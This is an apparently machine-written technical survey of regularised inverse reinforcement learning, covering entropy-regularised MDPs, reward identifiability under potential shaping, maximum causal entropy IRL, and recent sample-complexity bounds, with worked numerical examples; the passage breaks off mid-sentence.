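# Regularised inverse reinforcement learning algorithms for discrete and continuous action spaces

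## Recovering a reward from demonstrations, and why the policy is regularised

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that pursues it. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead takes a reward specified by a designer and searches for behaviour that maximises it. Arora and Doshi (2018), in a survey of the field, describe IRL as modelling another agent's preferences from what that agent does. The method is useful where people can show good behaviour more easily than they can score it. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, mentions physicians choosing treatments, customers redeeming coupons and expert pilots flying helicopters. In all of these, the analyst has a log of situations and choices but no record of rewards.

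Regularised IRL adds the assumption that the demonstrator maximises reward minus a convex penalty on its own policy. The usual penalty is negative entropy, which discourages predictable behaviour. Without some such assumption, the inverse problem has solutions that fit every demonstration without explaining the demonstrator's behaviour.

### The model and the inverse problem

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one received now. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value $V(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same expected sum when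 the first action is $a$, so $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$.

A policy also has an occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

$$d_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes these frequencies sum to one. The expected return of $\pi$ is then the average of $r$ under $d_\pi$, divided by $1-\gamma$. The policy and its occupancy determine each other in every state the agent visits, since dividing $d_\pi(s,a)$ by its sum over actions recovers $\pi(a\mid s)$. Many IRL algorithms therefore compare the learner with the expert through their occupancies.

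The inverse problem is to find a reward under which an expert policy $\pi_E$ is optimal, given demonstrations from $\pi_E$ and an MDP without its reward.

### Why a constant reward fits everything

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, and found the set too large to be useful. When the reward depends only on the state, their condition requires the expert's action to lead to next states whose expected value is at least as high as after any other action. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this from Bellman's optimality principle. If the reward is a constant $c$, every state is worth $c/(1-\gamma)$ whatever the agent does, so the condition holds for every action in every state, and every policy is optimal, including the expert's.

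More data cannot help, because the constant reward still fits when the analyst knows the expert's policy exactly. Ng and Russell therefore added a heuristic that selects, from the rewards that fit, the one that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This selection can be written as a linear programme, but the preference for wide separation is the analyst's choice and is not based on anything known about the expert.

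Random behaviour causes a further difficulty, because in an ordinary MDP an optimal policy mixes two actions only if their values are equal. A driver who takes the left road 80% of the time and the right road 20% must then be indifferent between them, and so must one who splits 50–50. The frequencies therefore give no information about how strongly a driver prefers one road.

### The regularised MDP

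Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, worked out what happens when the agent pays for the shape of its policy. Let $\Omega$, the policy regulariser, be a strongly convex function of the action distribution in a state. Strong convexity means that $\Omega$ curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. The agent maximises

$$J_\Omega(r,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\Omega(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

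In one state, with the action values $Q(s,\cdot)$ already in hand, the agent's problem is to choose a distribution $p$ over actions. The best it can achieve is the convex conjugate of $\Omega$:

$$\Omega^*(Q(s,\cdot))=\max_{p}\Big\{\sum_a p(a)\,Q(s,a)-\Omega(p)\Big\}.$$

The expression in braces is linear in $p$ minus a strongly convex function, so exactly one $p$ maximises it, and that $p$ equals the gradient $\nabla\Omega^*(Q(s,\cdot))$. The conjugate thus does the work that the plain maximum does in an ordinary MDP, and its gradient supplies the policy. Putting it into Bellman's recursion gives

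$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\Omega^*(Q(s',\cdot))\big].$$

Geist and colleagues proved that applying the associated operator to any two value functions shrinks the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Applying it repeatedly therefore converges to a single value function, and the policy derived from that function is the unique optimal policy.

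If $\Omega$ always lies between $L$ and $U$, the regularised optimal policy loses at most $(U-L)/(1-\gamma)$ of ordinary return compared with an unregularised optimum. For negative entropy over three actions, $U-L$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is about 110 units of reward. Whether that is a large loss depends on the scale of the rewards, so most algorithms multiply $\Omega$ by a coefficient $\lambda$, often called the temperature. Doubling both $\lambda$ and the reward leaves the policy unchanged, so behaviour determines the reward only relative to $\lambda$.

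One more object recurs throughout the subject. The Bregman divergence of $\Omega$ measures the gap between $\Omega$ at one distribution and the tangent drawn at another:

$$D_\Omega(p\,\|\,p')=\Omega(p)-\Omega(p')-\langle\nabla\Omega(p'),\,p-p'\rangle.$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when $p=p'$. For negative Shannon entropy it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a p(a)\ln\big(p(a)/p'(a)\big)$.

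### Shannon and Tsallis entropy worked through

Take $\Omega(p)=\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$, negative Shannon entropy. Attach a multiplier $\eta$ to the constraint that probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each $p(a)$ to zero:

$$Q(s,a)-\ln p(a)-1-\eta=0.$$

Hence $p(a)$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and normalising gives the softmax policy

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}.$$

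Substituting this back into the objective makes the conjugate $\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, the log-sum-exp. It lies between the largest action value and that value plus the logarithm of the number of actions. Bellman's recursion becomes the soft Bellman equation,

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\ln\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')}\Big].$$

Economists derived the same formula from dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, the agent sees a private random shock to the payoff of each action and deterministically chooses the action with the highest total. An outside observer sees the choices but not the shocks. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with unit scale and mean zero, this agent has the same action values and policy as an agent with entropy coefficient 1, so the two cannot be distinguished from logs of states and actions. The entropy term can therefore equally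 represent a preference for randomness or influences on the agent's choices that the analyst did not measure.

Tsallis entropy is a family with an index $q$, and $q=1$ gives back Shannon entropy. At $q=2$, with the scaling that Geist and colleagues use, the regulariser is $\Omega(p)=\tfrac12\big(\sum_a p(a)^2-1\big)$. The derivative condition is now $Q(s,a)-p(a)-\tau=0$ for every action with positive probability, where $\tau$ is the multiplier. An action whose value lies below $\tau$ would need a negative probability, so it gets zero:

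$$\pi(a\mid s)=\max\{Q(s,a)-\tau(s),\,0\},$$

with $\tau(s)$ set so that the probabilities sum to one. The machine-learning name for this rule is sparsemax.

Suppose a state offers three actions with values 2, 1.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, which sum to 12.87. For the Tsallis policy, keeping only the first two actions requires $(2-\tau)+(1.5-\tau)=1$, so $\tau=1.25$. The third action's value is below this threshold, so it is correctly excluded.

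| Action | Value Q | Shannon policy | Tsallis policy, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.574 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.348 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.078 | 0 |
| Conjugate | | 2.555 | 2.063 |

In the example, an agent with the Shannon regulariser that played the Tsallis column would score 2.437 instead of 2.555. The shortfall, 0.118, is exactly the KL divergence from the column it played to the column it should have played. KL is the Bregman divergence for the Shannon regulariser, and under that regulariser it equals the shortfall for any policy and any action values. An algorithm that reduces the divergence from an expert's policy therefore also reduces a loss of regularised value.

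The zero in the table matters for the inverse problem. Raise the value of action 3 from 0 to 1.2 and the Tsallis policy does not move, whereas the Shannon policy now plays action 3 about 22% of the time. An analyst who watches the Tsallis agent learns that action 3 is worth no more than 1.25 and nothing else about it. (Regularisers that keep every probability positive, as Shannon's does, go by the name "steep".)

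Closed forms like these two, which link policy and value, are rare. Jeon, Su and colleagues (*Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2020) knew of them only for Shannon entropy and for Tsallis entropy with $q$ equal to 1, 2 or infinity. For other regularisers, an algorithm has to solve for the normalising term numerically or avoid needing it.

### What the regulariser settles

When the policy is regularised, a constant reward still gives every action in a state the same value, so the agent picks the distribution that minimises the penalty $\Omega$. For Shannon and Tsallis entropy, this is the uniform distribution, so a constant reward explains only an agent that acts uniformly at random. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) also treats the KL divergence to a fixed reference policy as a regulariser, and with that choice of $\Omega$ a constant reward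 yields the reference policy.

Geist and colleagues conclude that IRL in a regularised MDP is no longer ill-posed. That is a little generous. Uniqueness runs from reward to policy, and they point out themselves that it does not run back. Ng, Harada and Russell had described the main reason in 1999 for ordinary MDPs. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, a potential, and replace the reward by

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

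This change to the reward is potential shaping, and it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The new action value is $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from every action value in a state lowers the conjugate by $\Phi(s)$ but does not change which distribution attains it. In the Bellman recursion, the lower value of the next state cancels the added $\gamma\Phi(s')$, so both sides equal $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. The argument does not depend on Shannon entropy, and Jeon and colleagues prove the result for a general strongly convex $\Omega$.

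A shaped reward can look very different from the original. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 for each step it spends at a goal and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma=0.9$. If the potential $\Phi$ is 10 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the shaped reward is 9 for entering the goal, 0 for staying and −9 for leaving. Someone reading the two rewards might describe different motives, but both rewards give the same optimal behaviour.

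For Shannon entropy, shaping is also the only ambiguity once the transitions and the discount factor are given. Kang, crediting Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021), states the theorem that two rewards have the same optimal policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term, averaged over next states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind from finite problems to general state and action spaces. The ambiguity is wider with Tsallis entropy at $q=2$, where the reward for action 3 in the earlier example can fall by any amount without changing behaviour.

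More precise identification would not remove a second limit. Under Shannon entropy, every policy that gives all actions positive probability is optimal for some reward. One such reward is always $\ln\pi_E(a\mid s)$, and the full set has a closed form. Such a policy therefore cannot contradict the assumption of regularised optimality, so a good fit is no evidence for it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) concludes that when the behavioural model is wrong, the recovered reward remains well defined but may not be the agent's actual reward. For example, if a driver drifts across the lane from tiredness, the recovered reward will favour drifting to some extent.

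### A penalty on the policy and a penalty on the reward

The word "regularisation" has a second use in this literature, and the two are easy to confuse. With both in place, a typical IRL objective reads

$$\max_r\Big\{J_\Omega(r,\pi_E)-\max_\pi J_\Omega(r,\pi)-\psi(r)\Big\}.$$

The difference between the two $J$ terms is never positive, and it is zero exactly when the expert's policy is optimal for $r$. Without $\psi$, all rewards that meet this condition would be equally good solutions. The policy regulariser $\Omega$ is part of the model of the demonstrator, so changing it changes which policy is optimal for each reward. The analyst chooses the reward regulariser $\psi$ to express a preference among candidate rewards, such as for small or smooth ones, and this choice does not affect which policy is optimal for a given reward.

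Reward regularisers were used in IRL before policy regularisers. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe how Ng and Russell's method caps the reward at a maximum and subtracts a multiple of its absolute size, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. Their agent had no policy regulariser.

$\psi$ also matters because the data are finite. If ten demonstrations pass through a state and all take the same action there, the softmax policy can match them perfectly only with an infinite gap between action values. A method that fits each state separately will then increase the size of the reward without limit unless $\psi$ penalises it.

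### What changes when actions are continuous

A robot's joint torques form a continuum, and the definitions above carry over with integrals in place of sums. Shannon regularisation becomes $\Omega(\pi)=\int\pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s)\,da$, and the optimal policy becomes

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\int e^{Q(s,b)}\,db}.$$

With continuous actions, $\pi$ is a probability density, which can exceed 1. A Gaussian policy with standard deviation 0.1 has a peak density of about 4 and an entropy of −0.88, whereas the entropy of a distribution over finitely many actions is never negative. As the Gaussian narrows, its peak density and the penalty $\Omega$ both grow without limit, so the bound on lost return given earlier no longer applies. Jeon and colleagues suspected that unbounded densities added variance to training in their continuous-control experiments.

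With a constant reward, the uniform policy is still the unique solution to the regularised problem when torques are confined to a bounded box. But when actions can take any real value, the problem has no solution, because no uniform distribution exists and entropy has no maximum.

The units used to measure actions can also change the strength of the regulariser. Measuring torque in units ten times smaller divides every density by ten. Under Shannon entropy, this shifts $\ln\pi$ by a constant without changing behaviour. Under Tsallis entropy with $q=2$, it divides the integral of $\pi^2$ by ten, which weakens the regulariser relative to the reward.

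For computation the main obstacle is the integral in the denominator. With three actions it is a sum of three exponentials. When $Q$ is a neural network over a seven-dimensional torque it usually has no closed form, and neither does the soft value, which is its logarithm. (If $Q$ happens to be a downward-curving quadratic in the action, the policy is Gaussian and the integral is easy.) The common way round, which Geist and colleagues describe for the reinforcement-learning algorithm soft actor-critic, is to train a second network as an explicit policy, often a Gaussian, and to estimate the value from actions sampled from it:

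$$V(s)\approx\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)-\ln\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

At the optimum, the bracket has the same value for every action, so one sample is enough. Away from the optimum, the estimate is below the true soft value by the KL divergence from the sampled policy to the optimal one. If two different torques work equally well, a single Gaussian cannot cover both peaks without also covering the gap between them, so some of that error remains however long training runs.

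## Maximum causal entropy with known dynamics: the computation and its sample guarantees

Most later regularised algorithms derive from maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. In 2010 Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey revised it to handle random transitions properly and called the new version maximum causal entropy IRL. Both versions assume that the analyst knows the transition probabilities. If there are also finitely many states and actions, the analyst can compute every quantity in the method to any accuracy, and the only remaining error comes from the limited number of demonstrations.

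### Matching the expert's features

The method describes each state-action pair by a list of numbers, its features $\phi(s,a)$. For a driver these might be speed, distance from the centre of the lane and whether the car has hit something. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r_\theta(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, and the method estimates the weights $\theta$. The vector $\bar\phi(\pi)$ is the average of the features under the occupancy measure of $\pi$, and $\bar\phi_E$ is their average in the demonstrations. The expected return of $\pi$ is $\theta\cdot\bar\phi(\pi)/(1-\gamma)$, so two policies with the same average features have the same expected return for every choice of weights.

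Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start their derivation here. A learner that matches the expert's average features does as well as the expert under the true reward, even though the learner does not know that reward. Usually many policies match, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy

$$H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}\big[-\ln\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

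The argument for preferring high entropy comes from game theory. If an adversary can choose the true distribution from all those that satisfy the constraints, predicting with the highest-entropy distribution among them minimises the worst-case expected log loss.

To solve the matching problem, attach a multiplier to each feature's constraint and call the vector of multipliers $\theta$. The problem becomes

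$$\min_\theta\;\max_\pi\;\Big\{\theta\cdot\bar\phi(\pi)+H(\pi)-\theta\cdot\bar\phi_E\Big\}.$$

For a fixed $\theta$, the inner maximisation is a Shannon-regularised MDP with reward $\theta\cdot\phi$, so the multipliers can serve as reward weights. The outer minimisation finds the weights that minimise the margin by which the best policy beats the expert. Up to scale, this is the IRL objective of the previous section with its sign reversed, without the reward regulariser $\psi$ or the expert's entropy, which does not depend on $\theta$.

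### Why the entropy has to be causal

The 2008 version gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. If the dynamics are deterministic, this agrees with the softmax policy. If they are random, the obvious extension multiplies the exponential by the probability of the trajectory's transitions. Gleave and Toyer show that this extension makes the modelled agent seek risk. Their example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, is an agent choosing between a long but sure path to a goal and a shortcut that may end badly.

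Suppose the sure path is worth 2, and the shortcut is worth 5 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The shortcut's expected value is 0.5, so a softmax agent takes it with probability $e^{0.5}/(e^{0.5}+e^{2})$, or 18%. In the trajectory formula, the sure path has weight $e^2=7.4$, the successful shortcut $0.1\,e^5=14.8$ and the failed one 0.9. An agent that followed this formula would take the shortcut 68% of the time, and 94% of its attempts would succeed, although the true chance of success is 10%. In effect, the formula lets the agent choose the lucky outcome, with a penalty of $\ln 10$, or 2.3, subtracted from its return.

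The mistake also distorts the inferred reward. If the demonstrator is the softmax agent but the analyst fits the trajectory formula, with the other two payoffs fixed at their true values, the maximum likelihood estimate of the prize is about 0.4 instead of 5. Under that formula, only a small prize can explain so few successful shortcuts.

The entropy of a whole trajectory is the entropy of the agent's choices plus the entropy of the transitions. Maximising the total therefore favours actions with unpredictable outcomes. Causal entropy includes only the entropy of the choices, each conditioned on what the agent knows when it acts. The min-max problem above uses this entropy, and the Shannon regulariser applies it in each state.

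### The algorithm and its cost

Each iteration first solves for the learner's policy under the current weights $\theta$. Soft value iteration starts from any initial values and applies the soft Bellman equation, with reward $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, repeatedly until the values converge. The learner's policy $\pi_\theta$ is the softmax of the resulting $Q$. If the task has a fixed number of steps, one backward pass from the last step to the first gives the exact solution, and the policy depends on the time step as well as the state.

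A forward pass then finds where this policy goes. Let $\rho_0$ be the starting distribution multiplied by $1-\gamma$, and push it through the dynamics:

$$\rho_{t+1}(s')=\gamma\sum_{s,a}\rho_t(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Summing $\rho_t$ over time gives the discounted frequency of each state. Multiplying by $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ gives the occupancy measure, and averaging the features under it gives $\bar\phi(\pi_\theta)$. The weights then move by a gradient step of size $\alpha$:

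$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\big(\bar\phi_E-\bar\phi(\pi_\theta)\big).$$

If the expert drives faster on average than the learner, the weight on speed goes up. The gradient is this simple because the policy is already optimal for the current weights. Changing $\theta$ also changes the optimal policy, but a small change from the optimum has no first-order effect on the objective.

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, one sweep of soft value iteration takes about $S^2A$ multiplications, because it visits every combination of state, action and next state. One step of the forward pass takes about the same number. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and $\gamma=0.99$, a sweep takes ten million multiplications. If each sweep multiplies the error by $\gamma$, reducing it a thousandfold takes about 690 sweeps, so a single gradient step needs about 7 billion multiplications for the policy alone. If each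 action can lead to at most five next states, the figure drops to about 34 million. Starting each solve from the previous solve's values reduces the computation further, because the weights change little between gradient steps.

Enumerating trajectories would be far worse, since four actions over 20 steps give about $10^{12}$ action sequences. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses the same problem in the 2008 version, where the normalising constant is a sum over all paths. It computes that constant and the gradient with a forward-backward recursion, without listing the paths, and its experiments use both in L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser that also estimates curvature.

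With linear rewards, the outer problem is convex. For a fixed policy, $\theta\cdot\bar\phi(\pi)+H(\pi)$ is affine in $\theta$, and the inner maximum over policies is convex because it is a maximum of affine functions. Subtracting the linear term $\theta\cdot\bar\phi_E$ preserves convexity. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes therefore approaches the lowest possible loss without getting stuck in a worse local minimum. The argument doesn't rely on Shannon entropy, so other policy regularisers also give a convex problem.

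If the reward is a neural network, the loss is still convex in the reward's values but usually not in the network's weights. Gleave and Toyer add that the feature-matching justification no longer applies, although the method still appears to work well in practice. Solving the MDP again at every gradient step is a bigger computational obstacle. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) differentiates the same soft Bellman equation to get its gradient, but single-loop algorithms like this one improve the policy only a little between reward steps instead of solving the MDP each time.

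### A two-state example

Suppose there are two states, 0 and 1, and each has one action that moves to state 0 and another that moves to state 1. The discount factor is 0.9. The reward is $\theta$ in state 1 and 0 in state 0, so the only feature is an indicator of state 1.

Both states lead to the same two destinations, so their soft values differ only by the immediate reward, and $V(1)-V(0)=\theta$. The two actions then differ in value by $0.9\,\theta$, and the learner moves to state 1 with probability $\sigma(0.9\,\theta)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. An expert with $\theta=1$ does so with probability 0.711.

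Suppose the agent starts in state 0. At every later step it is in state 1 with the same probability $p$, so the normalised discounted frequency of state 1 is $0.1\,(0.9+0.9^2+\dots)\,p=0.9\,p$, which is 0.640 for the expert. A learner that starts from $\theta=0$ moves at random and has a frequency of 0.45, so the first gradient is 0.19. With a step size of 4, the iterations run as follows.

| Gradient steps taken | θ | Probability of moving to state 1 | Frequency of state 1 | Gradient |
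|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.759 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.927 | 0.697 | 0.627 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.707 | 0.636 | 0.004 |

These steps reduce the loss $\ln(1+e^{0.9\theta})-0.640\,\theta$, which is the loss of a logistic regression. Its second derivative, $0.81\,p(1-p)$, is always positive but becomes tiny when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. If the expert almost always moves to state 1, the data therefore show that $\theta$ is large but give little information about how large.

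The estimate approaches the true weight because there is only one feature. Suppose a second feature, with weight $w$, is active whenever the agent chooses to move to state 1. The probability becomes $\sigma(0.9\,\theta+w)$, so the data determine only the sum $0.9\,\theta+w$, and the loss is flat along the direction that keeps this sum fixed. For example, $\theta=1,\ w=0$ fits as well as $\theta=0,\ w=0.9$, and the second reward is the first after potential shaping with $\Phi(1)=1$ and $\Phi(0)=0$. An analyst can rule out such directions by choosing features that cannot be combined into a shaping term, but that choice is an assumption about the expert that the demonstrations cannot test.

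### When maximum likelihood gives the same answer

The same update follows from modelling the demonstrator with the softmax policy and choosing the weights that make the observed actions most probable. Gleave and Toyer show that the gradient of this log-likelihood is again expert features minus learner features, provided that the frequencies of next states in the data match the true transition probabilities exactly. (With a discount factor, the log-probability of the action at step $t$ is weighted by $\gamma^t$, so the objective is no longer a true log-likelihood.) When transitions are random, a finite set of demonstrations will almost never meet this condition, but Gleave and Toyer call the match a reasonable approximation for large datasets.

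Later work often omits the condition. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which studies a learner that updates its weights from small batches of demonstrations, describes the log-likelihood of a batch as concave, with exactly this gradient. In general, that is correct only if transitions are deterministic.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, May 2026) establishes when the two objectives agree. It considers tasks with a fixed number of steps $T$ and no discounting, where both states and actions may be continuous. The paper measures entropy against a reference measure of finite total mass, such as length on a bounded interval. This applies directly to torques confined to a box, but unbounded torques would need another reference measure, such as a Gaussian.

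Let $\lambda$ be the temperature. With unlimited demonstrations, which statisticians call the population level, the min-max loss equals $\lambda$ times the negative log-likelihood, so both have the same minimisers. With $n$ demonstrations, the two are related by

$$\hat L_{\text{min-max}}(r)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\delta_t^{\,i}=\lambda\,\hat L_{\text{likelihood}}(r),\qquad \delta_t=V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

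The correction $\delta_t$ measures how much better the next state was than expected, given the action. The random starting state contributes a similar term. Each $\delta_t$ averages to zero over infinitely many demonstrations but not over ten, and because $\delta_t$ depends on the candidate reward through $V$, the remaining error shifts the minimum. When transitions and the starting state are deterministic, every correction is zero and the two objectives agree on any dataset.

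The correction can also destroy convexity, as the paper shows with a task of two steps, two states $x$ and $y$, and two actions $a$ and $b$. The agent starts in $x$, where $a$ always leads to $y$ and $b$ leads to either state with equal probability. Only the second step gives rewards, with $a$ earning $\theta_x$ in state $x$ and $\theta_y$ in state $y$, and $b$ earning nothing. The data consist of one demonstration, in which the agent chose $b$, landed in $y$ by chance and chose $a$ there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour evaluate the negative log-likelihood at two settings of the weights and at their midpoint. Their formulas also give the other two columns.

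| Weights (θx, θy) | Min-max loss | Correction | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |

The negative log-likelihood is not convex, because it is higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The two observed choices favour different weights. Choosing $b$ at the first step is likely only if $x$ is worth about as much as $y$ or more, whereas choosing $a$ in $y$ is likely only if $\theta_y$ is high, which makes $y$ more valuable. The min-max loss avoids this conflict because it depends on the demonstration only through its feature totals. However, it treats the chance arrival in $y$ as though the agent had brought it about.

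Random transitions add variance to the min-max estimate. The likelihood largely avoids this variance because it conditions on the states that actually occurred. The analyst therefore chooses between a convex problem with a noisier answer and a non-convex problem whose exact solution would be more precise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally tractable in this setting, even with finitely many states.

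They also prove that min-max IRL can be equivalent to behavioural cloning, which fits a policy by supervised learning. The equivalence holds when the reward class consists of $\lambda\ln p(a\mid s)$ for every policy $p$ in a given class. The soft value of every state is then zero under each reward, so the luck terms vanish, and min-max IRL gives exactly the same answer as behavioural cloning over those policies, on any dataset and under any transitions. Any advantage IRL has in imitating the expert must therefore come from the choice of reward class. IRL needs fewer demonstrations if a few reward features explain the expert but the resulting policy is complicated. Cloning is the better choice if the policy is simple and no reward in the class produces it.

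### How many demonstrations the min-max method needs

According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, earlier analyses of IRL bounded the excess loss at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of expert trajectories, with a constant that grew as the square of the horizon. Guarantees for the reward weights also required the expert to cover the whole state space. Their 2026 paper improves the rate to $n^{-1}$ and drops the coverage requirement.

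The two-state example shows where the improvement comes from. Suppose the demonstrations show state 1 with frequency 0.66 instead of 0.640. The excess loss of the estimated weight is at most the error in the weight times the error in the frequency. If the analyst knows only that $\theta$ lies between −5 and 5, the weight error could be as large as 6, which gives a crude bound of $6\times0.02=0.12$. But solving $0.9\,\sigma(0.9\,\theta)=0.66$ gives $\theta=1.12$, so the actual weight error is 0.12 and the product is 0.0025. Halving the frequency error halves the crude bound but cuts the product to about a quarter. Since the frequency error falls as $n^{-1/2}$, the crude bound falls as $n^{-1/2}$ and the product as $n^{-1}$.

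For this to work in general, a small error in the features must lead to only a small error in the weights. Curvature at the true weights does not guarantee this, because the loss could flatten a short distance away and the estimate could then land far from the true weights. Pseudo-self-concordance rules this out by requiring that the curvature change by at most a fixed factor for each unit moved in $\theta$. In the two-state example, moving $\theta$ by 1 changes the curvature by a factor of at most $e^{0.9}$, about 2.5. Going from 0 to 1 lowers it only from 0.203 to 0.166.

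Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the property for every entropy-regularised min-max problem with bounded linear features. The rate of change is at most $B/\lambda$, where $B$ bounds how far the actions along a trajectory can shift the expected feature totals. This limit is looser at lower temperatures $\lambda$, because a nearly deterministic agent can switch its behaviour abruptly when the weights change slightly.

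Let $\theta_\star$ be the best weights in the class, $\hat\theta$ the estimate and $H_\star$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $\theta_\star$. Once $n$ is large enough, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$(\hat\theta-\theta_\star)^{\top}H_\star(\hat\theta-\theta_\star)\;\lesssim\;\frac{d_\star\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

up to a term in $1/n^2$ (the symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors). The KL divergence from the expert's trajectories to the learner's exceeds the smallest achievable value by at most a constant times the same quantity divided by $\lambda$. The effective dimension $d_\star$ equals $\lambda$ times the number of features when transitions are deterministic and some reward in the class explains the expert exactly. Random transitions raise it, which is the luck noise again.

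The rate applies to a squared error, so the error in the weights falls as $n^{-1/2}$, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. For long demonstrations from the two-state expert, the standard error of $\hat\theta$ is about $0.56/\sqrt n$, or 0.06 with 100 demonstrations. The matrix $H_\star$ gives little weight to directions in which changing the reward weights barely changes the expert's behaviour. The theorem therefore allows large errors in those directions, and these errors may matter if the dynamics change.

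A lower bound shows that the rate is close to the best possible. Even if the expert's weights are known to lie in any given small neighbourhood, for every estimator some weights in that neighbourhood make the same squared error at least a constant times $\lambda d/n$ with probability at least one half, where $d$ is the number of features. This matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors if transitions are deterministic and the class contains the expert's reward. With random transitions, a gap remains between the two bounds.

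The theorem has several requirements:

- The reward is linear in known, bounded features, and the weights lie in a bounded set.
- No combination of the features leaves behaviour unchanged. (The proof can also work around such combinations by estimating only the rest.)
- The demonstrations are independent complete trajectories, and their number exceeds a threshold that rises as the temperature or the smallest curvature falls. A second version of the theorem removes the threshold in exchange for larger constants.
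- The learner has access to the MDP and can compute the optimal regularised value of any candidate reward.

Even if the expert is not optimal for any reward in the class, the estimate approaches the weights whose trajectory distribution is closest to the expert's in KL divergence.

In imitation learning, lost return often matters more than KL divergence. If the true reward belongs to the reward class, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the learner's shortfall in return by twice the sampling error in the demonstrated returns, plus $\lambda$ times the largest possible difference in entropy between two policies. The sampling term falls as $n^{-1/2}$. They contrast this with a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues, which shows that with continuous actions, a broad class of offline methods that ignore the dynamics, including behavioural cloning, can make errors that grow exponentially with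 the horizon. As stated, however, the IRL bound is vacuous for continuous actions, because entropy then has no lower limit. The proof needs only the learner's entropy minus the expert's, which is bounded above whenever the expert's entropy is finite.

Access to the MDP is the most demanding requirement. The guarantees apply to the exact minimiser, and finding it in a continuous problem means solving a continuous regularised MDP for many rewards. The paper proposes a repeated game in which one player adjusts the reward by gradient steps and the other improves the policy. If both players' cumulative regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds $K$, the loss of the average reward is within order $K^{-1/2}$ of the optimum. Gradient steps meet this condition for the reward player, but for policies that improve a little each round, the cited guarantees cover only finite MDPs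 and MDPs with a linear structure. The paper is entirely theoretical and calls for experiments on how its results carry over to practical problems.

### Convex programmes for continuous spaces, without entropy

Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, avoid solving any MDP inside the loop. They assume bounded state and action spaces and dynamics that change smoothly with the state and action. Their expert minimises an ordinary discounted cost $c(x,a)$ with no policy regulariser, so the machinery of soft values does not apply. They use linear-programming duality instead. A cost explains the expert if there is a function $u$ of the state for which the slack

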